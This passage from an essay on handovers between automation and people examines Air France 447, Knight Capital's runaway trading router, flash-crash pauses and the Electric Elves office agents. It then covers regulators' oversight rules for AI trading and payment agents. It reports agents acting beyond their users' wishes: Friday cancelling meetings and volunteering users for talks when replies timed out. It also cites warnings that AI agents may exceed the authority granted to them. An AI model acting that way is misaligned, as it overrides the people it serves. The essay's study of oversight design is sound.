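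Taking hold of the controls is also much easier than regaining control of the vehicle. In a driving simulator, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after a handover to steer steadily. Drivers did better when the automation switched off at predictable intervals than when it switched off because they had looked away from the road. Flying at high altitude is a different task, but on flight 447 the continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the handover. A designer who allows three seconds for a takeover is probably allowing only enough time for people to grab the wheel.

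Evidence from control rooms is more mixed. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments on automation, including simulated process control. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people performed worse when it failed, especially if it had been choosing actions as well as analysing information. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find this trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic plant simulator. Professional crews with years of training may be better protected than the students in many laboratory studies, so a company should be wary of applying figures from either kind of experiment to its own operators.

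Bainbridge's claim about skill also needs some refinement. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found their manual control and instrument scanning mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. The crew of flight 447 failed at both manual control and this kind of thinking.

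More recently, in medicine, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In the examinations they still did without AI, the share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The comparison used 1,443 patients from the three months before and the three months after the doctors began using AI. It had no control group, so other changes may explain part of the fall. If the AI caused most of it, skill can decline within months.

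Before the accident, Airbus and Air France had some evidence of how crews coped when the autopilot handed back control. The BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which A330s and similar A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. All the crews kept control, and most stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude apart from deliberate descents. But the BEA found no sign that any of them had followed the procedure for unreliable speeds, which Airbus, Air France and the regulators had treated as a safeguard. Four of the crews had not recognised the problem.

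That all 13 crews succeeded is weak evidence that h, the chance in the threshold rule that the human gets it right, was 100%. Even if one crew in 20 lost control after such a failure, there would be about an even chance of seeing no losses of control in 13 cases. The crews' failure to use the procedure was a much better warning.

### Four possible remedies

The autopilot would have had difficulty warning the crew earlier, since the readings failed within about two seconds, whereas designers of warnings for grid operators can aim for 35 minutes' notice. But the captain knew about the storms, and according to the BEA, waiting until the aircraft had crossed them would have delayed his rest by only about 15 minutes. When a machine can't predict its own failure, the people planning the work can at least put the most experienced person on duty for the riskiest period.

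Alternate law was already something like a gradual handover. In pitch, the computers still held the flight path if the pilot left the stick alone. In roll, his stick moved the control surfaces directly, and he had to correct every disturbance himself. The BEA suggests this difference may have contributed to his excessive nose-up inputs. A partial handover can reduce the operator's workload, but she also has to work out which part she now controls.

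The messages could also have included the reason for the handover. The BEA recommended that Europe's aviation regulator study a dedicated warning. Such a warning would probably have saved time, but the pilots noticed within 11 seconds that they had lost the speeds and still did not turn to the procedure for unreliable speeds. In earlier incidents, some crews had decided that this procedure did not apply to them because they were certain the speeds were wrong, rather than just "unreliable". A more useful message would include the pitch and thrust to hold, as well as the fact that the speeds are invalid.

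Regular manual practice addresses Bainbridge's point most directly, and after the accident Air France added simulator sessions on high-altitude flight in alternate law and on approaching a stall. How pilots practise matters as much as how many hours they practise. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as stalls, first as they were familiar from training and then unexpectedly. The pilots handled the familiar versions well but responded more slowly and less consistently when surprised. Tests of whether staff can still run a plant by hand can likewise overstate their ability if they know what is coming.

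### Should the autopilot have kept flying?

Some designers would draw the opposite lesson, that a capable machine should keep control through the emergency. The simulation without pilot inputs supports them, and so does the BEA's finding that this kind of icing usually lasts only one or two minutes. Bainbridge herself accepted that the response has to be automatic when a fault develops too fast for a person to handle.

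An autopilot that keeps flying with faulty readings can also be deadly. In 1996 a Birgenair Boeing 757 took off from the Dominican Republic with a blocked probe that made the captain's speed reading far too high. The autopilot stayed on and raised the nose while the automatic throttle reduced thrust, and the aircraft lost speed and crashed into the sea. Checking that sensors agree is not a complete safeguard either. In two of the earlier Airbus incidents, pilots switched the autopilot back on when two speed readings agreed but were both wrong.

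A safer fallback would hold suitable pitch and engine thrust without using speed readings. The aircraft can measure both without Pitot probes, and the procedure for pilots already contains a table of values for level flight. An autopilot could use that table for a minute or two while it explained the problem. Freezing the last command would not be enough. On flight 447, the system locked thrust at about 84% of the engine's rated fan speed because it had been slowing the aircraft slightly, but level flight needed about 95%.

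Suppose this fallback is safe 95% of the time, and the crew responds correctly 80% of the time when handed control without notice but 98% of the time after a minute to prepare. An immediate handover then fails in 20% of cases, and a delayed one in about 7%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the choice between human and machine can change from one minute to the next. Over the years, however, a machine that handles the first minute of every emergency leaves its operators with even less practice for emergencies it can't handle.

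### The appeal verdict

The BEA does not assign blame. That was left to the French courts, which took much longer. In April 2023 a court acquitted Airbus and Air France, finding some imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the crash (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed that decision, convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). Both companies said they would appeal (DW, *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash*, 2026). Airbus's appeal will go to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases (Airbus, *AF447 Flight*, 2026).

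The Paris appeal court's list of faults, *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), treats the display as a cause of the deaths. The judges held that a message in the first seconds explaining the origin of the failure would have allowed the crew to react properly. They also faulted Airbus for not introducing a stall recovery procedure before the accident and for failing to keep airlines informed. They faulted Air France for inadequate training and for making too little use of its crews' reports of earlier incidents. They rejected the defence that the pilots' errors alone caused the crash. Based on the experts' evidence, the court considered the aircraft still recoverable at 35,000 feet, roughly its altitude when the captain returned, but the BEA thought it was doubtless too late by then.

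The court also found that Airbus had underrated the failure by classing it as "major" instead of "hazardous", a category that would have allowed regulators to ground the aircraft. After the crash, test pilots from the European regulator tried the failure in a simulator and confirmed the "major" rating. But test pilots who know that the speed readings are about to fail are not surprised, so their performance is weak evidence of how a crew would respond at night in the fourth hour of a quiet flight.

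## Forty-five minutes of faulty trading: Knight Capital

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a fault at the American stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. Knight's staff had about ten times as long to respond as the crew of flight 447 and, unlike the pilots, they could switch the system off. Instead, they tried to repair it while it ran. The faulty trading lasted about 45 minutes and cost the company more than $460 million.

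Knight accounted for roughly a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the accident, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

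### Old code on the eighth server

SMARS contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that the customer's order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything started it.

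In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to begin on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's old flag, a yes-or-no marker that tells the router which function to run. Technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but one technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

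When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg. The defective code processed only 212 customer orders but made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system detected that customers already had their shares, but it did not pass this on to the router. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of other shares.

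SMARS did not estimate whether its own decisions were right, so any warning had to come from the systems around it.

### Ninety-seven emails

One of those systems began emailing warnings to a group of staff at about 8:01, when SMARS started processing some customers' orders for trading before the official opening. The emails named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. According to the SEC, nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

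Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average after the market opened at 9:30, but an engineer could have spent an hour on the error before then at almost no cost.

If Knight had simply turned each email into an alarm, 97 messages in 89 minutes would have meant about 65 alarms an hour, more than five times the target that Emerson lists for one control-room operator. The error still deserved attention because it mentioned a function that Knight had retired nine years earlier, and because it appeared on the first day of the new programme. A better design would have grouped the messages into a single alert, sent it to a named person, and kept the router disconnected if that person hadn't replied by 9:30, when the market opened.

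### Stop first, then diagnose

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an internal account, the 33 Account. Their monitoring tool raised no alerts and did not display limits, so they had to remember that this account's limit was $2 million. The tool also fell behind during heavy trading. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

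Knight's technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing an update is often sensible when a system misbehaves soon afterwards, but here it let Power Peg start on those seven servers as well. The old version had been safe only while no incoming order carried the flag, and customers' orders now did.

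As at Milford Haven, stopping the system did not require a diagnosis. The team needed only to see that the router was buying and selling far more shares than customers had ordered, although repairing it safely required understanding the code, the flag and the state of all eight servers. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally and had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

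A rough calculation shows how little evidence such a decision requires. Let q be the probability that the router is faulty, r the cost per minute of letting a faulty router run, and s the cost per minute of stopping it, mainly in lost business. If diagnosis takes m minutes, leaving the router on costs q × r × m on average, and stopping it costs s × m. Stopping is cheaper when:

q > s/r

The length of the diagnosis cancels out, so nobody has to estimate it. At Knight, r was about $10 million a minute. If stopping had cost $100,000 a minute (an invented figure), a probability of just over 1% that the trading was faulty would have justified stopping. The calculation assumes that stopping has no large one-off cost, which is not always true in financial markets.

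### Five seconds in May 2010

An automatic stop had worked well two years earlier. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, in what is now called the flash crash. A joint report published that September by the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, describes an automated programme to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The programme aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other traders passed the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the programme sold faster.

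Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME, the exchange where E-minis trade, said their price fell 12.75 points in about half a second, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices briefly widened from its usual 0.25 points to 6.5. CME's system then automatically paused trading for five seconds. This safeguard checks for a chain reaction among stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can trigger the next.

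CME Group (2010) explained that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. New buyers arrived, and the price steadied and then rose when trading resumed. The five-second pause interrupted the chain of sales and let buyers' orders collect. It was too short for a person to investigate anything, but it gave people a more orderly market in which to judge what to do next.

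People need longer pauses to make sense of news. US exchanges adopted a market-wide circuit breaker after the crash of October 1987, and Connault's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* quotes its purpose as giving traders more opportunity to assess information. It halted the market only once before 2020. By 23 March 2020, the S&P 500 had fallen 7% in a day four times that year, triggering a halt each time, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020). These halts last 15 minutes. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee on the flash crash concluded that CME's five-second pause had worked but might be too short after a major news event.

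### When a pause does harm

CME Group credited its pause with the rally that restored order to the share market that day. That probably gives the pause too much credit, because many individual shares kept falling after the futures had recovered.

Part of the reason, according to the joint report, was that many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the risk. Each firm's pause was reasonable, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers. Some sell orders could then be filled only at "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as a penny that dealers had posted without expecting to trade. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before. CME's pause stopped buyers and sellers together, whereas a firm that pauses alone leaves everyone else trading in a market with fewer orders.

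A pause at a single exchange can have the same effect, because orders may move to other exchanges with fewer buyers. In June 2010 the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual stocks that applied across all US markets. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the rule as a five-minute halt after a stock's price swings 10% within five minutes.

Stopping an agent can also prevent it from completing a hedge, a trade that offsets the risk of another. Suppose an agent buys $50 million of shares and is about to sell futures to protect against a fall. If the firm stops it between the two trades and the market drops 2%, the firm loses $1 million that the second trade would have saved. WatersTechnology's *Revisiting Circuit Breakers After Black Monday* similarly objects that shutting down a market maker (a firm that continually offers to buy and sell) can leave it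 exposed when a quick fix might have solved the problem.

A firm can reduce this danger by blocking orders that add to its risk and allowing those that reduce it. But if the faulty program decides which orders reduce risk, the fault may continue. People therefore need a separate way to trade out of positions after a shutdown. Knight would have needed one too, because stopping SMARS would have left the firm holding the shares it had already bought.

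### Limits, kill switches and circuit breakers

The SEC had adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, well before Knight's accident. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have the wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. It also covers customers who send their own orders through a broker's connection. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

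Knight had such controls in several systems that handled orders before they reached SMARS, but too few at the last point before the market. A price limit did not apply to orders customers had placed for the opening auction, including the 212 that set off the fault. One of Knight's trading groups automatically shut down some strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but the router had no such shutdown.

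Knight could have connected the 33 Account's $2 million limit to the router. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in under a second. Even a limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, with a loss of roughly $7 million at the average rate. A firm can therefore set the limit high enough that it rarely interrupts normal trading and still catch a fault this extreme.

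The EU's rules on algorithmic trading are more specific about how to stop trading. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders. Their systems must also disable any strategy that has run a preset number of times and keep it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Knight's router, by contrast, kept running until somebody stopped it.

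| Control | What sets it off | How it bears on Knight's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order that is too large, mispriced or duplicated, or that exceeds a capital limit | A limit inside the router could have stopped the fault within seconds. |
| Limit on repeated executions | Too many runs of the same strategy | It would probably have stopped Power Peg early. |
| Kill switch | A person or an automatic rule | Staff needed a rule for when to use it. |
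| Single-stock circuit breaker | A large, fast price move | It would have missed stocks whose prices moved slowly or very little. |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | A steep fall in the S&P 500 | It was too broad for a fault in 154 stocks. |

Circuit breakers are a poor substitute for a firm's own limits because they are triggered by price moves, and Knight's fault was the number of orders it sent. The SEC linked Knight's trades to price moves of more than 5% in only 75 of the 154 stocks.

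Knight had also received a warning about its controls in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live prices, an error that cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether other systems could send bad orders. After the 2012 accident, it paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

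### AI agents that trade and pay

Knight's router followed fixed instructions, but some brokers are now exploring agents that devise trading strategies and execute orders with varying amounts of human oversight, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*.

FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, warned in its December 2025 annual oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority that a user meant to give them. For generative AI more broadly, the report also describes logs of prompts and outputs and a record of which model version a firm used, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Such records would help a firm find the cause of a fault but would not stop it.

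FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, which followed in January 2026, adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. A human trader would find it odd that one customer's order had led to 19,000 trades, even without a written rule, but an agent may need an explicit limit.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets international standards, went further in its final guidance of 15 October 2026, calling on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, as The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports. The FSB also dropped its June draft's recommendation that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents don't reason as people do.

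Knight's accident suggests that firms should base these triggers on quantities they can measure outside the agent, such as its total position, its losses and the number of orders it sends. A rule based on the agent's own doubts will not trigger when the agent is confident and wrong. Knight's router averaged almost 1,500 trades a second, which is too fast for a person to approve each one, but an operator can approve a limit in advance and the agent can ask again when it reaches that limit.

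In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is working on similar questions for payments. In October 2026 it was planning a framework to cover agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (PYMNTS, 2026). It published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that firms must understand how much autonomy their systems have and how to control them in real time and under stress. A firm and its senior managers remain responsible even when another company supplies the agent.

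The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by a customer's agent. Firms need to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. A bank that accepts such payments has much the same role as a broker under Rule 15c3-5, as the last check before somebody else's software moves money.

Stopping first is often easier with payments than with trades. Banks already hold some payments when they suspect fraud, and delaying a £5,000 transfer by an hour usually does little harm, though it could matter on the day someone buys a house. Once the money has gone, the bank may not be able to get it back.

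*Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, argues that the implications of agents depend on their access and the controls around them as well as on the model's capability. The paper is not official policy. A customer can apply this argument without knowing anything about the model. If an agent can spend only from a prepaid wallet holding £200, it can lose at most £200, however badly it misreads its instructions.

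## When the human does not answer: the Electric Elves

An agent that asks for approval also needs a way to decide what to do if nobody replies. Researchers at the University of Southern California met this problem in 2000, when they began using a set of office assistants called the Electric Elves. The stakes were far lower than at a refinery or a stockbroker, since a mistake meant a missed meeting or an unwanted lunch. But the agents ran around the clock for months and made many thousands of decisions about whether to ask.

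Each member of the group had an agent called Friday, named after Robinson Crusoe's servant. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes how Friday tracked its user through her calendar, her computer activity, infrared sensors in the building and a GPS receiver on a handheld computer. If she seemed likely to miss a meeting, Friday could ask whether to delay it, cancel it or let it start without her. It could also volunteer her to give a talk. She usually knew better than Friday whether she would arrive on time, but she might not see its question, leaving her colleagues waiting in the meeting room.

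### A time limit that made things worse

When a decision came up, the first version of Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked its user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard program used her answers to build two decision trees (branching series of simple tests), one for choosing an action and one for choosing whether to ask first.

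*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports that early tests were promising. But once Friday had passed a decision to its user, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues who had turned up for meetings were left waiting for an answer they never got. Waymo's driverless cars made the same mistake in a San Francisco blackout 25 years later.

The researchers then added a five-minute limit. If the user did not reply before it expired, Friday took the action its first tree recommended. One Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give, and on another occasion cancelled his meeting with the division director. Another Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

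When the user did not answer within the time limit, Friday made decisions that she had wanted to make herself, though it was no better at making them than before. The trees also ignored the consequences of actions, so they treated cancelling a meeting with the director like any other action. Because Friday chose each five-minute delay separately, it never compared a long series of them with a single longer one. Scerri and colleagues thought the trees might eventually have learned all the exceptions, but only from a very large number of examples.

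### Taking the decision back

The researchers replaced the trees with transfer-of-control strategies, which are plans made in advance for who holds a decision and for how long. H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. D stands for an action that moves the deadline, such as postponing a meeting by 15 minutes. Under HDHA, the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting, gives the human more time and then decides for itself.

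To compare strategies, the researchers estimated how good each party's decision would be, how soon the human would reply, how much waiting would harm the team, and how disruptive it would be to move the deadline. Users took about five minutes on average to answer a question on their office computer and about an hour on a handheld one. They took about two days to decide whether to give a talk.

| Situation | Act at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
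|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in her office | 14.8 | -277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | -60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away and not an active participant | 14.6 | -2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

*Expected value of four strategies in the model of Scerri and colleagues. The huge negative values come from assuming that the cost of waiting grows exponentially, so the ranking matters more than the amounts.*

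In the last row, asking first is no better than acting at once, because an absent user is unlikely to reply before the harm of making a roomful of people wait outweighs the benefit of her answer. The model also explains why the five-minute limit failed. H(5)A works well when Friday's decision is about as good as its user's, but badly when hers is ten times as good.

To let Friday choose among strategies as circumstances changed, the researchers used a Markov decision process, which describes a problem mathematically as a set of states. For each state, it lists the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each possible next state, and the reward or cost. A standard algorithm then repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, until it finds the best action in every state.

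For a meeting, each of the 2,800 states combined the time, the user's location, any reply from her and any earlier delays. Friday received a reward if the meeting took place, and a larger one if its user attended. It received penalties for colleagues' waiting time, for rescheduling and for interrupting the user, with a larger penalty for a phone message than for a window on her screen. The penalty grew with each further delay, and the researchers made it infinite for a fourth.

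Chalupsky and colleagues give an example of the resulting behaviour. If the user has not arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks her what to do. If she is still absent at the start, it waits. Five minutes later, it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes without her approval. By then, postponing is a modest and fairly safe step, unlike cancelling.

### Results from the office and from simulations

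Chalupsky and colleagues count 1,128 monitored meetings, of which agents rescheduled 230 automatically and people rescheduled 55 by hand. Scerri and colleagues give a lower total, nearly 700 meetings in seven months, so the figures only roughly show how much the group used the system. They also report that the agents never repeated the four serious errors after the change. The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

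This is encouraging, but the users were about ten members of the research group, and nobody ran the old and new versions side by side. The counts also don't show how many of the 230 automatic changes the users would have rejected. Some people started arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting. Others disliked having their location posted on a web page. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective, includes privacy and social norms among the project's lessons.

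Scerri and colleagues also simulated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, including an agent that could always answer immediately but less well than the others. In 70% of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When delay did very little harm, it was usually best to give the decision to the most capable party and wait. When delay did a lot of harm, the agent did best to give that party a brief chance to answer and then act. Strategies with more transfers helped mainly between these extremes.

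Another experiment varied the penalty for rescheduling a meeting. Friday asked most often when the penalty was moderate. When it was low, a mistake did little harm, so Friday could make the change without asking. When it was very high, Friday could confidently leave the time as it was. Raising the penalty for an action may therefore make an agent ask about it less, because the agent no longer considers the action worth taking.

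Some decisions did not need the full decision process. The group chose speakers for its research meetings by auction, and the agent had to decide when to stop taking bids. The researchers found that three lines of code, which waited for the human and then acted, closed the auctions at nearly the same times as the full process, because conditions hardly varied from one auction to the next.

### When to stop waiting

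The best moment to take a decision back follows from a short calculation. Suppose the human replies at a constant rate r, so that in any brief interval dt she replies with probability r × dt, however long the agent has already waited. Her decision is worth q_h, the agent's is worth q_a, and waiting until time t costs w(t) in total. If the agent asks at time 0 and takes the decision back at time T, the expected value is:

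V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ r e^(-rt) [q_h - w(t)] dt + e^(-rT) [q_a - w(T)]

The integral covers replies that arrive before T. The other term covers silence, which lasts until T with probability e^(-rT). Differentiating with respect to T gives:

V′(T) = e^(-rT) [r(q_h - q_a) - w′(T)]

Waiting longer helps as long as the bracket is positive. If the cost of each further minute keeps rising, the agent should take the decision back when:

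w′(t) = r(q_h - q_a)

The left-hand side is the loss per minute from waiting a moment longer. The right-hand side is the gain per minute, which is the chance per minute of a reply multiplied by how much better the human's decision would be.

Suppose r is 0.1 per minute, so that a reply takes ten minutes on average, and the human's decision is worth 4 units more than the agent's. Let w(t) = 0.02t². Then w′(t) = 0.04t, and the agent should stop waiting when 0.04t = 0.1 × 4, which is after ten minutes.

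| Agent takes the decision back after | Chance of a reply by then | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0% | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 39% | 1.21 |
| 10 minutes | 63% | 1.47 |
| 20 minutes | 86% | 1.08 |
| Never | 100% | 0 |

In this example, waiting indefinitely is no better than never asking. The human's better decision adds 4 units, but waiting for it loses 4 units on average.

The agent should wait less time for a slower operator. If replies take 20 minutes on average, r is 0.05 and the agent should stop waiting after five minutes. If operators are missing the deadline, extending it would probably do more harm through delay than good through extra replies, unless their decisions are much better than the agent's.

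The agent's best choice also depends on how the cost of waiting grows. Each minute of waiting is worth 0.4 units. If it costs a steady 0.3, the agent should never take the decision back, and if it costs a steady 0.5, the agent should not ask at all. Scerri and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the chance of a reply stays constant and the cost of waiting does not accelerate, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting, even if the total cost could become large.

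In the threshold rule, q_h - q_a is (h - p) × c_err, the difference between the operator's and the agent's chances of being right, multiplied by the cost of an error. For the overloaded line, if the operator has a 95% chance of being right, the agent has a 93% chance, and an error costs $200,000, then q_h - q_a is $4,000. At r = 0.1, another minute of waiting is worth $400, so the agent should act once the overloaded line adds more than $400 of risk a minute. If the agent had only a 60% chance of being right, another minute would be worth $7,000.

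### What to do in the meantime

An agent may be able to reduce the harm caused by waiting. Suppose that after ten minutes of silence in the example above, it can take a step that resets this harm to its starting rate. Waiting another ten minutes would then be worth 1.47 units, so the step is worthwhile if the loss from taking it is smaller than that. Scerri and colleagues found that such steps help most when the chance of a reply is neither very high nor very low, since an operator who is about to answer doesn't need the extra time and one who has gone home won't use it.

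On the grid, the agent could make a small, reversible shift of output from one power station to another to slow the heating of the line. A firewall agent that detects a laptop sending data to an unfamiliar address could cut only that connection. If the transfer turns out to be a legitimate backup, someone can restart it.

Reversing a command does not always reverse its effects. Closing a circuit breaker restores a factory's power in seconds, but it does not soften glass that has already hardened in the furnace. A firewall agent could also block the connection the administrator needs to undo the block. Designers therefore have to check how long the fallback action can continue before it does lasting harm, and whether the operator will still be able to reverse it.

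They also have to decide in advance what silence means.

| Situation | Fallback action while waiting | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| A line is overloaded and getting hotter. | Shift some output between power stations. | Act: complete the shift. |
| A laptop is sending data to an unfamiliar address. | Cut that connection. | Hold: keep it cut and call a second person. |
| A repaired line is ready for service, but a crew may still be working on it. | Leave the line disconnected. | Hold, however long it takes. |
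| An agent is sending far more commands than its task requires. | Block new commands from outside the agent. | Shut down, and let a person restart it. |

If the human doesn't answer, the agent should act when delay is doing harm and it has a reasonably safe action that people can reverse. Holding is better when the situation is stable, or when a mistake would be irreversible, as it would be for the repair crew. Shutting down suits a process that is itself causing the damage, provided that it is safe to switch off. Knight Capital's order router was safe to switch off, but an autopilot in flight or a hospital's power supply is not.

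When the situation is getting worse and every effective action is irreversible, the agent can try someone else, since a strategy can pass a decision to several people in turn. A shift supervisor who replies within two minutes may be more useful than an expert who takes an hour. If nobody is likely to answer in time, only emergency powers will help.

Scerri and colleagues also suggest that the agent could take a reversible action and let the user undo it afterwards. This goes further than Sheridan and Verplank's sixth level, where the human can stop the computer only before it acts. It saves time, but the operator has to notice the action while she can still undo it, so the agent should tell her the deadline for doing so.

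The Elves' users could also set firm limits. Some forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime, and others required them to ask in certain situations. The planning algorithm followed these rules even when breaking them would have increased expected value. It also avoided actions that might lead to a state in which the rules forbade every action. On the grid, a company could forbid the agent to enter any state in which only an unapproved power cut would save the line. The agent would then have to ask, or reduce the load, while milder remedies were still available.

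### Unknown reply times and moving deadlines

The waiting formula requires a reply rate, which designers rarely know. An average rate can also mislead, because it combines times when the operator is at her desk with times when she is away. Suppose she is equally likely to be at her desk, where she replies at a rate of 0.2 per minute, or away, where she never replies. The average rate is 0.1, as before, but each minute of silence makes it more likely that she is away. After five minutes without a reply, the chance that she is at her desk has dropped from 50% to about 27%. With the same costs, the agent should stop waiting after a little over five minutes instead of ten.

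The agent could do better by checking whether the operator is there, as Friday did with its location sensors. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) proposes learning a model of the operator's responses from records of behaviour and using it to plan how she and the automation share control. The records come from a simulation of human thinking, so the model still needs testing on real operators. Even real records may not help much in an emergency if they were collected during routine operation.

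An error in the estimated reply rate does not always matter. When Scerri and colleagues varied the average response time, the number of states in which Friday asked changed sharply around one value and little elsewhere. A designer can, for example, double or halve the estimate to see whether the agent's behaviour changes, and collect more data if it does.

Deadlines can also move while the agent waits. If a second line trips, the operator may have three minutes instead of 15, and the timer the agent set at the start will be wrong. The Elves' decision process could adapt when the user changed location because it had already calculated the best action for each state, but it could not adapt to events its designers had left out. The agent also has to allow for the time its own action takes. If a shift in output takes four minutes to cool the line, the agent must act at least four minutes before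 the line would trip.

The formula also treats the agent's ability as fixed. While the agent waits, more readings may improve its decision, which is a reason to wait longer. But its plan may also become less useful, because an adjustment that would have been enough at two minutes may be too small at nine. The Elves' designers also assumed that any reply from the user was correct. That was more reasonable for a user answering questions about her own plans than it would be for an operator diagnosing a fault.

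Later researchers have applied the same ideas to physical systems. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004), in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, extended the strategies to groups of many drones and a few people, using software that moves around the group and either obtains human input or makes the decision itself. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) gives a rule for switching control repeatedly during a task. The rule is based on the expected future losses under machine and human control, the penalty for switching, and how likely the human is to override the machine. The machine can take over from the human only if both agree. This protects the human's authority, but an operator who has collapsed or left the room cannot agree, so a system with this rule would need a separate time limit for that case.

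Agents that work on a computer can often do something useful while they wait for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that leave a question pending, continue with work that does not depend on it, and withdraw the question if they find the answer themselves. These agents lose less by waiting, and no deadline has to move, but the model assumes that the agent's searches and the human's answers have fixed reliability. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that transfer-of-control strategies could govern when modern agents act, ask for information, seek permission or hand back control. The models behind these strategies would have to cover uncertain tool results, permissions, and whether actions are reversible, as well as whether a human is available.

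Scerri and colleagues acknowledged that their method plans for one decision at a time, whereas an operator with many questions will answer each more slowly. If ten agents question the operator in the worked example at the same time, each might start with a reply rate of about 0.01 per minute instead of 0.1. By the formula, they should all stop waiting after one minute and act on their own judgement.

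## When every machine asks at once: Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

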